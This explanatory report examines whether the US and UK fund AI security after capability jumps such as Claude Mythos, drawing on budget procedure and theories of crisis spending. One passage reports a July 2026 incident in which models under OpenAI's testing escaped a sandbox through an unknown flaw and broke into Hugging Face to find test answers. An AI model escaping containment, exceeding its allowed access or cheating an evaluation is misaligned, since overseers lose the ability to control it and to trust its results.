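# Government investment in AI security after sudden jumps in AI capability

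## What counts as AI security spending, a capability jump and lasting investment

AI security is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes testing AI models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft, defending computer networks against attackers who use AI, and keeping AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) within the limits their operators set. Companies do much of this work, and governments pay for some of it. A capability jump is a release that shows AI can do something important that officials had not expected or prepared for. There have been several since the start of 2025. A government may respond to a jump with money, rules, or neither. It is unclear whether governments will fund AI security after a jump, and whether they will keep funding it once the alarm fades.

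As of December 2026, the US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department just renamed CAISSI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Federal funding expires on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expects another stopgap instead of full-year budgets. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). So Congress has not yet passed its first full-year budget since the AI surprises of spring 2026, and a new majority may finish the budget that the current one drafted.

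### Four kinds of public spending

A headline figure for government spending on AI can contain four quite different things, and only three of them are AI security.

One kind of AI security spending is paying specialists to test what a model can do, ideally before its public release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with £66 million a year, for example, tests leading models before and after release. It also studies how people can keep control of a system whose aims differ from their own, so this category includes research on containing agents.

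Governments can also pay to protect models and the data centres that run them. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A rival can also "distil" a model by training a new one on its answers. Tracing such copying is one task that governments can fund. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) mentions a memo in which the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil and copy American models. Companies are mostly responsible for guarding the weights, so much of the spending never appears in a public budget.

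AI security spending also includes defending infrastructure (power, water, banks, telephone networks) against attackers who use AI. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would normally lead this work. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* describes the government's usual role as a coordinator between big technology vendors and utilities that struggle to update their equipment. This spending is hard to count because a water company patches its software in the same way whether or not the attacker uses AI. A reasonable rule is to count an increase in spending as AI security only when the government gives AI as a reason for it.

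The last kind is AI or computing that a government buys for its own use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. Buying a model does not make it harder to steal or the agency's use of it safer, and it may create new things to protect. This spending also rises as AI becomes more useful, whether or not anyone is worried about harm, so including it would make spending in almost any year look like a response to danger. It could also distort the totals. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and adding that multi-year investment to the institute's annual budget would make British AI security spending look more than twenty times larger than it is.

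Whether buying an AI model counts as security spending depends on the purpose of the purchase. An agency that buys a model to find and fix vulnerabilities in hospital software is defending infrastructure, while the same licence bought for drafting memos is an ordinary purchase.

### Three jumps and one incident

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed almost as well as the best American reasoning models, and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights. Investors reacted first, and on 27 January shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that train most AI models, fell 17 percent. The reported training cost was startlingly low. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, puts the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at $5.6 million, compared with an estimated $78 million for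 OpenAI's GPT-4o. The $5.6 million excludes hardware, staff and experiments.

R1 surprised officials because the Biden administration had restricted chip exports in the belief that computing power gave American firms a decisive lead. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that R1 called that belief into question. RUSI points out that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the controls covered them, so R1 was weaker evidence against the belief than it looked. Both think tanks reject the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. R1 showed that a rival was catching up but revealed no new way to do harm. Governments would naturally respond to that by spending on chips and data centres, and CSIS recommended more AI infrastructure. R1 is therefore a capability jump, but a poor test of whether jumps produce spending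 on security.

Claude Mythos Preview is a much better example of a capability jump. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it could be used to attack other people's software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. When they gave Anthropic's previous best model a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos did so 181 times. This skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for it, so other companies could expect their models to gain it the same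 way.

That is a developer's account of its own product, but a government laboratory checked part of it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems and doesn't show whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended ones.

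The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the big banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Some people in government already knew about the model, since Anthropic had briefed CISA among others. But CISA still had no access to it two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, considers the surprise partly self-inflicted, because the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain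 risk in March, which made it harder for the company to show the government what was coming. The label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and finished the same 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so two companies now had models that could do it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially beat even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off break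 from the trend or the start of a steeper one, because its longest tasks had become too easy to measure the change.

The events of July 2026 were different, and surprised officials by showing that a leading developer could lose control of its own test. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in a piece of supporting software and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

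This was an incident, meaning a failure of containment, more than a capability jump, since AISI had already shown that models of this class could carry out long attacks. It did add some evidence about capability, because AISI's simulations had no defenders, while Hugging Face is a real company with a security team. OpenAI concluded that abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. Still, the two kinds of event call for different responses. A jump exposes gaps in what the government knows and can defend, and filling them means paying for testers and engineers. An accident at a company raises questions about the company's conduct, which a legislature can address with a law that costs the treasury little.

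After the break-in, members of Congress called for both remedies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model, according to the Office of Ted Lieu. Representative Jay Obernolte concluded that the federal testing body needs adequate resources, as Whitford (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*. Mythos and the break-in came three months apart, before the same budget, so anyone who treats them as one event will attribute to capability jumps money that an accident helped to raise.

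### How American budget money works

A promise of federal money can mean several things. A budget request is the president's proposal, and Congress may provide less. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration asked for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program and Congress provided $78.1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. An authorisation is a law that creates or permits a programme and may name a spending level, but it provides no money. The bill described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which would write CAISI into law, is an authorisation. The money comes from an appropriation, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September. If Congress has not passed its appropriations in time, it can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running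 mostly at last year's level and generally bars new programmes. The White House may ask for exceptions, which are called anomalies, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Congress can also provide money through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate and often provides a one-time sum. It can later move such spending into the regular budget. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) notes that the Senate's draft defence bill would shift $69 billion in this way.

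### A test of lasting investment

Spending on AI security is lasting investment if it has a recurring line in an agency's budget, if that line stays above its pre-shock level after inflation for at least five annual budgets, and if it survives a change of political control. In symbols, let B₀ be the last annual budget before the shock, Bₜ the budget t years later, and P the price level. The middle condition is then

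Bₜ × (P₀ / Pₜ) > B₀ for t = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

With inflation at 3 percent, a $100 million budget line has to exceed about $116 million by the fifth year to count as lasting investment. A line that Congress freezes at $100 million falls short in the first year.

The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems, is an example of what the test catches. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, the fund received $25 million a year from 2019 to 2021, then $1 billion from the 2021 pandemic relief law, a reconciliation act. Congress added $50 million in 2023, took back $100 million in 2024, and provided $5 million for 2026, a fifth of the annual amount before the relief law, even without adjusting for inflation.

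The $1 billion probably still did some good, since the fund has paid for 74 projects. The test measures only whether funding continues, not whether it was spent well. But continuity is a large part of the value of AI security spending. AISI's hardest tasks went from useful to nearly obsolete within months, so a testing body with a single grant would soon be using outdated tests on new models. The test is less informative for a programme that did not exist before the shock, because its starting level is zero and any surviving sum passes. Whether that sum is big enough needs a separate judgement.

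The political condition is needed because five budgets can pass under one party. Bailey argues that AI policy made by executive order disappears when power changes hands, while the technical work survives. CAISI, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, fits this so far, having survived Donald Trump's repeal of the order behind it. However, the office's survival is weaker evidence of lasting investment than the survival of its funding would be. The handover in January 2027 will be only a partial test, because Trump remains president and most spending bills still need 60 votes in the Senate.

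The jumps of 2026 are too recent to show more than early signs. Mythos and GPT-5.5 arrived during fiscal year 2026, so the five budgets run from 2027 to 2031. None of the twelve bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. After the Treasury secretary called in the bankers in April, Senate appropriators expressed concern in their draft text for the department that AI models could exploit unknown flaws at financial institutions, and they ordered a briefing on the risk within 180 days. They kept the department's Cybersecurity Enhancement Account at the previous year's $59 million, which is a small cut after inflation.

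## How a shock becomes a budget decision

Legislatures often give a scare attention but no money, as Senate appropriators did after Mythos. Roughly five steps have to happen before an event changes a budget. Officials have to notice it and decide what kind of problem it is. Someone has to have a proposal that fits that kind of problem, and a person with influence over the budget has to sponsor it. Then a spending bill has to be open for changes at the right time. Political scientists have mostly studied the earlier steps, but after Mythos the last step was the slowest.

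### From an event to a proposal

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described government as three mostly separate streams. The first is problems, which are conditions that officials have come to believe they should do something about. The second is proposals, which specialists develop for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Policy changes when an advocate joins the three during a brief "window" of opportunity. A crisis can open a window, but the advocate who uses it usually brings a solution that predates the crisis.

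After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, for example, Congress created programmes to strengthen science and technology education, and defined them so broadly that they became a basis for general student aid, including loans. Baumgartner (2009), in *Taking Advantage of “Crisis”*, recalls taking out one of these loans as a first-year student in 1976.

If Kingdon is right, a jump in AI capability should lead governments to fund AI proposals that are already in circulation and have a sponsor. Proposals existed in April 2026. The previous October, the White House budget office (OMB) had made AI a research priority for the 2027 budget, including the security of AI systems and people's ability to understand and control them, according to *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* by GovWin, which sells market research to government contractors. Sponsorship was the weak point. CAISI was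 the obvious office to request more money, but its new director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, but a company can't write an agency's budget request.

Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon used the idea of a focusing event too broadly, counting powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences along with disasters. Birkland defines it more narrowly as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to greater harm to come. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most events of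 this kind change which issues dominate a policy area, and that interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue.

Mythos fits the definition only partly. It was sudden, and banks were an identifiable group at risk, but the harm was hypothetical and Anthropic had briefed some officials beforehand. The July break-in at Hugging Face had an actual victim, so Birkland's account suggests it should have had more effect on Congress, although one company draws much less sympathy than a flooded town.

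The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about attention in general. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a cycle with five stages. First, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. Second, an event causes alarm, together with confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. Third, people learn what the fix would cost and who would pay. Fourth, interest declines. Fifth, the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many other people. That describes commercial AI rather well, since Mythos's hacking skill came from the same general improvements that customers pay for. An advocate who accepts Downs's account should try to get money into law within months, before the costs become clear.

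### Mostly small changes, occasionally a very large one

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner started from outcomes rather than events. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, governments can attend to only a few problems at a time and underreact to the rest. Pressure builds, and when an issue gets attention, governments may make a large policy change all at once.

Budgets change the way this theory suggests. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, calculated 3,831 annual changes across 66 categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2012. The great majority lie between a 5 percent cut and a 15 percent increase, as Baumgartner (2012) notes in *Discrediting the Status Quo*. Medium-sized changes are scarce, but some increases are so large that Baumgartner's chart groups everything above 150 percent in a single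 bar. If budgets adjusted smoothly to many separate pressures, the changes would form something like a bell curve, with many more medium-sized increases and cuts. L-kurtosis, a measure of this shape, rises towards 1 as more of the changes are either near the middle or very far from it. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and 0.621 for the US budget. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found a common pattern in many Western democracies, so it isn't unique to the US.

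After a jump in AI capability, the safest forecast for an AI security budget is a small change. There is a slim chance of an enormous change, and a 40 percent increase is less likely than it might seem.

It is less clear that crises cause the enormous changes. Sometimes they obviously do. In Baumgartner's 2009 figures, disaster relief rose 651 percent in 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, and fell 91 percent the year after. But Medicare spending rose almost 300 percent in 1967, and Baumgartner could not find a crisis that caused it. Epp and Baumgartner also cite British research in which about half of the large policy shifts were procedural or happened with almost no public attention.

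How sharply a budget changes also depends on the type of spending. Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, counted the most extreme 10 percent of annual budget changes between 1947 and 2009. Disaster relief had 26 of them, general science had one, and military research and development had none. This suggests that if officials classify AI security as research, its budget will probably change slowly, and if they classify it as emergency spending, its budget could surge and then collapse. Epp and Baumgartner found that 38 percent of large changes were at least half reversed within four years. Part of the difference between categories is due to size, however. Military research is so large that a programme within it can triple without causing an extreme change in the total.

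These findings are hard to apply to CAISI because the data leave out categories that start below $50 million, and CAISI has $10 million. Tripling its budget would be a very large percentage change but would cost only $20 million more. Baumgartner's 2012 article describes a model by John Padgett in which senior officials approve small requests with little review and scrutinize large ones. If that is right, the main obstacle to a larger CAISI is that it has no one to make the request.

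Epp and Baumgartner found that large budget changes also become less likely as the parties in the House grow further apart. They put the drop at about 90 percent between the least and most polarised years, but their published coefficient implies that the odds fall by closer to two thirds. Their model explains little of the variation. They found no clear effect from one party controlling the whole government or from a new president's first budget, so the change of control in January 2027 is little reason to expect a large increase.

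These accounts disagree most about repeated scares. Downs would expect the public to be bored by a second and third scare. Jones and Baumgartner would expect ignored warnings to add up until a later event, perhaps a smaller one, sets off a very large response. Kingdon would ask whether anyone had prepared a better proposal between scares. So far, 2026 doesn't clearly fit any of these accounts. In November, seven months after Mythos, the Associated Press was still describing growing public anxiety about AI agents, so attention had not faded, but CAISI still had $10 million.

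### Would a warning shot work?

Many people who worry about AI expect a visible scare, which they call a warning shot, to prompt action that forecasts could not. They argue that people discount dangers they have only read about, and that an event makes facts that were already public feel real. They usually cite Sputnik as evidence. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile six weeks before it launched the satellite, without alarming most Americans. After the launch, federal funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF) tripled in a year, and the government created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA in 1958, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*.

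Mythos supports the part of the argument about attention, since it got the heads of the big banks summoned to the Treasury, which forecasts of AI hacking had not achieved. Forecasts had not been useless either, since OMB put AI security on its list of research priorities six months before Mythos. (Naming a priority is free, of course.)

How a shock affects budgets depends on how the people who control them interpret it, and they tend to interpret it through disputes they are already having. DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case. Most of the public debate about it concerned a race with China. RUSI describes commentators claiming that China was leapfrogging the United States and that export controls had failed. Officials could instead have treated R1 as a security problem, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Seeing AI as a race can even make testing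 models for dangerous abilities look like a competitive disadvantage.

Seeing R1 as part of a race did not bring much public research money either. In the months after its release, President Trump proposed cutting the NSF by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent. The proposed cuts came alongside a wider fight with universities, and Marginal Revolution grants that some of the trends were older. It therefore overstates R1's role when it presents the cuts as a retreat by a country that had answered Sputnik with ambition. Still, the episode shows that a shock can matter little to a government that has already decided what it wants to do.

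Something similar happened in the House five weeks after Mythos. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) lists AI with quantum computing and advanced manufacturing under countering China. It announces more money for the bureau that enforces export controls and doesn't mention hacking by AI.

RUSI also suggests that if China did overtake the United States, it might do so gradually, by putting AI to better use across its economy. American officials might realise this only slowly, because no single event would warn them.

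Events that hurt nobody can still change policy, which weakens the objection that a jump in AI capability without victims won't count as a disaster. Sputnik hurt nobody. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 caused no immediate deaths but still led to much tighter nuclear regulation, though much of the cost fell on power companies rather than the federal budget. Both events were easy to picture, however, because Sputnik passed overhead every 96 minutes and the reactor was near a state capital. Mythos was harder to picture because it was a report about software flaws. If companies fix the flaws in time, nothing visible happens, and it is hard to justify next year's budget by pointing to an attack that never took place.

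The warning-shot argument is therefore right that a shock draws attention, but it leaves out the steps between attention and funding. In 2026, the American budget calendar made those steps unusually slow.

### The calendar after Mythos

The White House released its budget request for fiscal year 2027 on 3 April 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos four days later. Agencies had prepared much of the request well before then, while Congress was still working on the 2026 budgets, according to GovWin's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. The White House (2026) had time to include the final wording of only three of the twelve spending bills for 2026, the three that became law in November 2025.

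The House moved quickly. Its appropriations committee approved some of the spending ceilings for individual bills on 22 April, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch*. The subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, and therefore CAISI, amended and approved its draft on 30 April, and the full committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. A member can add a line in those three weeks if someone supplies an amount and names an office to receive it, but an agency probably needs longer to work out what a new kind of model means for its staffing. The bill's total was slightly lower than the year before, so new money for AI testing would have required cuts to something else.

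The Senate committee released its text for the same agencies on 12 November, so it had plenty of time to take account of both Mythos and the July break-in. By the end of that month, the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate had passed none, according to International Business Times UK.

| Date | Step | Days after Mythos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2026 | White House releases the 2027 request | −4 |
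| 30 April 2026 | House subcommittee takes up the Commerce bill | 23 |
| 13 May 2026 | Full House committee approves it | 36 |
| 2 September 2026 | President signs a continuing resolution | 148 |
| 12 November 2026 | Senate committee releases its version | 219 |
| 11 December 2026 | Continuing resolution expires | 248 |
| 1 February 2027 | White House request for 2028 falls due | 300 |
| 31 March 2027 | Possible end of the next stopgap | 358 |
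| 1 October 2027 | Fiscal year 2028 begins | 542 |

When fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, a continuing resolution was funding federal agencies. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Its spending levels came from the 2026 laws, and Mythos had no effect on them.

The staff summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* lists the resolution's exceptions, which include the 2030 census, weather satellites and preparations for the 2028 Olympics. None is for testing AI models. The law extends legal protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks, but that costs almost nothing. Two of the exceptions pay for "national security systems", meaning the government's most sensitive military and intelligence networks. Some of that money may help defend against AI-enabled attackers,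 but the summary doesn't give AI as the reason for the funding, so the money doesn't count as AI security spending.

The first regular budget request that can include a response to Mythos is the one for fiscal year 2028, which is due by law by the first Monday in February 2027. If Congress finished on time, the money would arrive on 1 October 2027, almost 18 months after the announcement. If fiscal year 2028 also began with a stopgap lasting until the end of March, the wait would be nearly two years. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete would grow about fourteenfold during an 18-month wait.

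Congress can act sooner because it doesn't need a request to add money to the 2027 bills. Agencies could then start spending when a full-year bill passes, perhaps around April 2027 if the next stopgap runs to the end of March. But Congress may never finish the 2027 bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* counts four occasions since 2000 when lawmakers gave up on at least one regular bill and extended the stopgap for the whole year. In that case a new AI programme would need its own exception or have to wait for 2028.

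### Faster routes

The quickest way to get a large sum is a supplemental appropriation, a separate spending law outside the yearly cycle. Congress passed one three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2026, however, funding for the Iran war was already ahead of any AI request. On 19 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was arguing for $200 billion for the war, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter. By November the president wanted $350 billion for the Pentagon, and Cyprus Mail's *Congress struggles to avert US shutdown as Iran war divides lawmakers* (2026) reports that Democrats were debating whether to risk a shutdown over war funding. A bill that size could include $50 million for AI testing without the cost attracting attention, but if the bill failed, the AI money would be lost too. Reconciliation, another route, can take months because Congress has to pass a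 budget resolution first.

For small sums, an agency can use money it already has. It can transfer funds between accounts if it has legal authority, or reprogram them for a different purpose within the same account, usually after notifying the appropriations committees. Either can take weeks instead of years. Doubling CAISI's budget would require only $10 million, and the continuing resolution's ban on new programmes shouldn't prevent this, since CAISI was already testing models in 2026. The Technology Modernization Fund is another source, because the resolution lets it keep investing its existing balance. It could pay to replace old federal computer systems, which can remove flaws that an AI attacker would exploit. But moving money takes it from another programme, and the office that receives it has no guarantee of getting it again next year.

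Exceptions to a stopgap can also deliver money quickly. In late November, the White House sent Congress a new list for a continuing resolution that could last until 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes requests for $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon programme and more than $20 billion for submarines. None of the items it names concerns AI security. The budget calendar explains why no ordinary request had responded to Mythos by December, but not why the September exceptions and the November requests Akin describes include nothing for AI testing, which would have cost a tiny fraction of the price of a submarine.

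### Separating the jump from earlier plans

If Congress gives CAISI more money for 2027, people would credit Mythos for the increase, perhaps wrongly. AI budgets were growing before April 2026, and advocates have an interest in linking what they already wanted to the latest scare.

Conveniently, the White House published its plans four days before the jump. Anything in the request of 3 April was coming anyway, at least as far as the administration was concerned. The FBI's request for $166 million for AI tools to respond to terrorism is one example, which GovWin's account of federal AI investments mentions. If Congress provides it, Mythos had nothing to do with the request. (Nor is it AI security spending, since the FBI wants the tools for its own use.)

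Comparing the final budget with the request isn't enough, though, because Congress often rejects cuts that a president proposes. The estimate needs a comparison with similar budget lines that have no connection to AI. If R is the amount the White House requested before the jump and E is the amount Congress enacts, a rough estimate is

effect of the jump ≈ (E − R) / R for the AI line − (E − R) / R for similar lines.

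Suppose the White House asked for $10 million for AI testing and Congress gave $15 million, 50 percent more. If Congress also gave comparable science offices 20 percent more than requested, only the remaining 30 points, or $3 million, plausibly came from the jump in AI capability. The same comparison can reveal an effect when Congress funds AI testing exactly as requested but cuts similar budget lines by 10 percent. An analyst should choose the comparison lines before looking at the results, because with a few dozen small offices to pick from, it is easy to find some that give the desired answer.

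The reports that accompany appropriations bills are also useful, because appropriators explain their reasons in them. A report that cites AI-enabled attacks is better evidence than a speech about them, but it isn't proof, because people use a crisis to justify things they already supported, as Baumgartner's student loan illustrates. A jump can still cause the funding of an old proposal. If specialists had asked for a bigger testing office for three years and Congress paid for it only after Mythos, the jump probably did cause the spending. Attribution depends on whether the money was already in the budget plans.

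The effects of Mythos and the July break-in on funding are harder to separate. The House committee approved its Commerce bill after Mythos but before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, while the Senate text came after both. If the Senate version gives AI testing more money than the House version, the difference is a crude first guess at how much the break-in and the later alarms added. It is crude because the two chambers disagree about budgets every year, and a midterm election was held nine days before the Senate published its text.

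## How long the money lasted after earlier shocks

Some economists expect public spending to stay at a higher level after an emergency, while people who work on disasters and epidemics expect it to shrink until the next one. Sputnik, the anthrax letters of 2001, the Ebola and COVID-19 epidemics and the SolarWinds hack all led to new federal spending. Some of it lasted for decades, and some had almost disappeared five years later.

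### Ratchet or relapse

Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, studied British public spending since the late nineteenth century. It rose sharply in each world war and fell afterwards, but each time it levelled off well above its pre-war level. They argued that in quiet times people have a fairly stable idea of how much tax is tolerable, which holds spending below what the government, and often the same taxpayers, would like. In their account, people accept higher taxes during a war and continue to accept them when it ends. The government can then afford things it already wanted, and it also has to pay new bills such as war pensions. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

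According to the Independent Institute's summary, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of government in the United States, and that each crisis left legacies that long outlived it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

Both arguments are hard to apply to a $10 million testing office. Displacement works through people's tolerance of taxes, and AI security is too cheap to affect anyone's tax bill. Total spending can also ratchet up while the programme created by a crisis shrinks, because the government spends the extra revenue on something else. A crisis may also leave behind a law or an agency with very little money.

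The opposing view, common in public health, is that governments spend heavily during an outbreak and promise to be ready for the next one, then let the preparations decay once the outbreak ends. People in the field call this the cycle of panic and neglect. It resembles Downs's cycle of public attention but adds the claim that prevention budgets suffer most.

### What voters reward

Elections may explain the neglect. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the vote in about 3,100 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They then added up each kind over the three years before an election. In simplified form, their model was

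vote share of the president's party = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + county effect + year effect.

The model uses the logarithms of damage and spending, both measured in dollars per person. The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the year effect removes changes shared by the whole country, so the estimates depend on changes within counties.

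Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes for the president's party. In the fuller version of their model, the coefficient on relief spending (β₂) is 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gains the party about 0.77 percentage points there. They estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Their estimate for preparedness spending is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

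Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1 percent more on it reduced damage in the next election cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over the two previous cycles averaged $670 million, so each dollar prevented about

0.105 × $47.0 billion / $670 million ≈ $7.37

of damage in one cycle, and about $15 over the life of the investment. These figures are rough. The standard error of the estimate allows anything from under $2 to about $13 for the single cycle, and an average says little about what the next dollar would do. Still, even the low end is more than a dollar. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

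Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals. Relief spent on shared goods, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. People usually cite the study for the broader finding that voters reward relief and not prevention, but nearly all AI security spending buys shared goods. A politician who funds a team to clean up after AI-enabled attacks may therefore get no more credit than one who funds testers to prevent them.

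Voters may also be more open to prevention than their votes suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded in 2022 that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study in which Bechtel and Mannino found that opponents of preparedness spending were mostly misinformed about its advantages, and that a lack of disaster experience did not explain their opposition. If so, a clear account of what the money buys would do more for prevention budgets than another AI scare. These findings do not overturn Healy and Malhotra's, because people can support flood defences when asked but never think of them when they vote.

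### Sputnik brought two surges

US spending surged twice, for different reasons, and the surge after Sputnik was much the smaller of the two. The popular story combines them into one response to Sputnik. The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* presents a new education law, NASA and the Moon landing as a single response, and Marginal Revolution also counts NASA's rise to nearly 5 percent of federal spending as part of that response.

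Part of that first surge was already under way when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had announced a satellite project in 1955 and was developing long-range missiles. Congress had raised the National Science Foundation's appropriation from $16 million in 1956 to $40 million in 1957, partly because of reports that the Soviet Union was training more scientists. NASA grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which dated from 1915 and had about 8,000 staff.

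President Eisenhower resisted much of the rest. He told reporters that the satellite did not add to his worries about national security, and he had secret evidence from spy planes that Soviet missiles were less of a threat than the public feared. He also wanted a balanced budget. He asked for a modest education programme that would end after four years. Members of Congress who had been trying for years to pass federal aid to schools saw an opportunity, and the National Defense Education Act of 1958 provided for more than $1 billion.

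Much of this money lasted. The National Science Foundation received $134 million in 1959 and nearly $500 million in 1968. Congress kept renewing the education act, and its student loans, later called Perkins loans, continued until 2017. The military research agency ARPA ran most of the country's space projects at first but soon lost them to NASA and the armed services. It survived by taking on other work, including the computer network that led to the internet.

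NASA spent $744 million in fiscal year 1961, up from the $89 million its predecessor spent in 1958. Some of the increase wasn't new money, because it came with projects and staff that NASA took over from the military. Eisenhower left office in January 1961 without approving a Moon landing.

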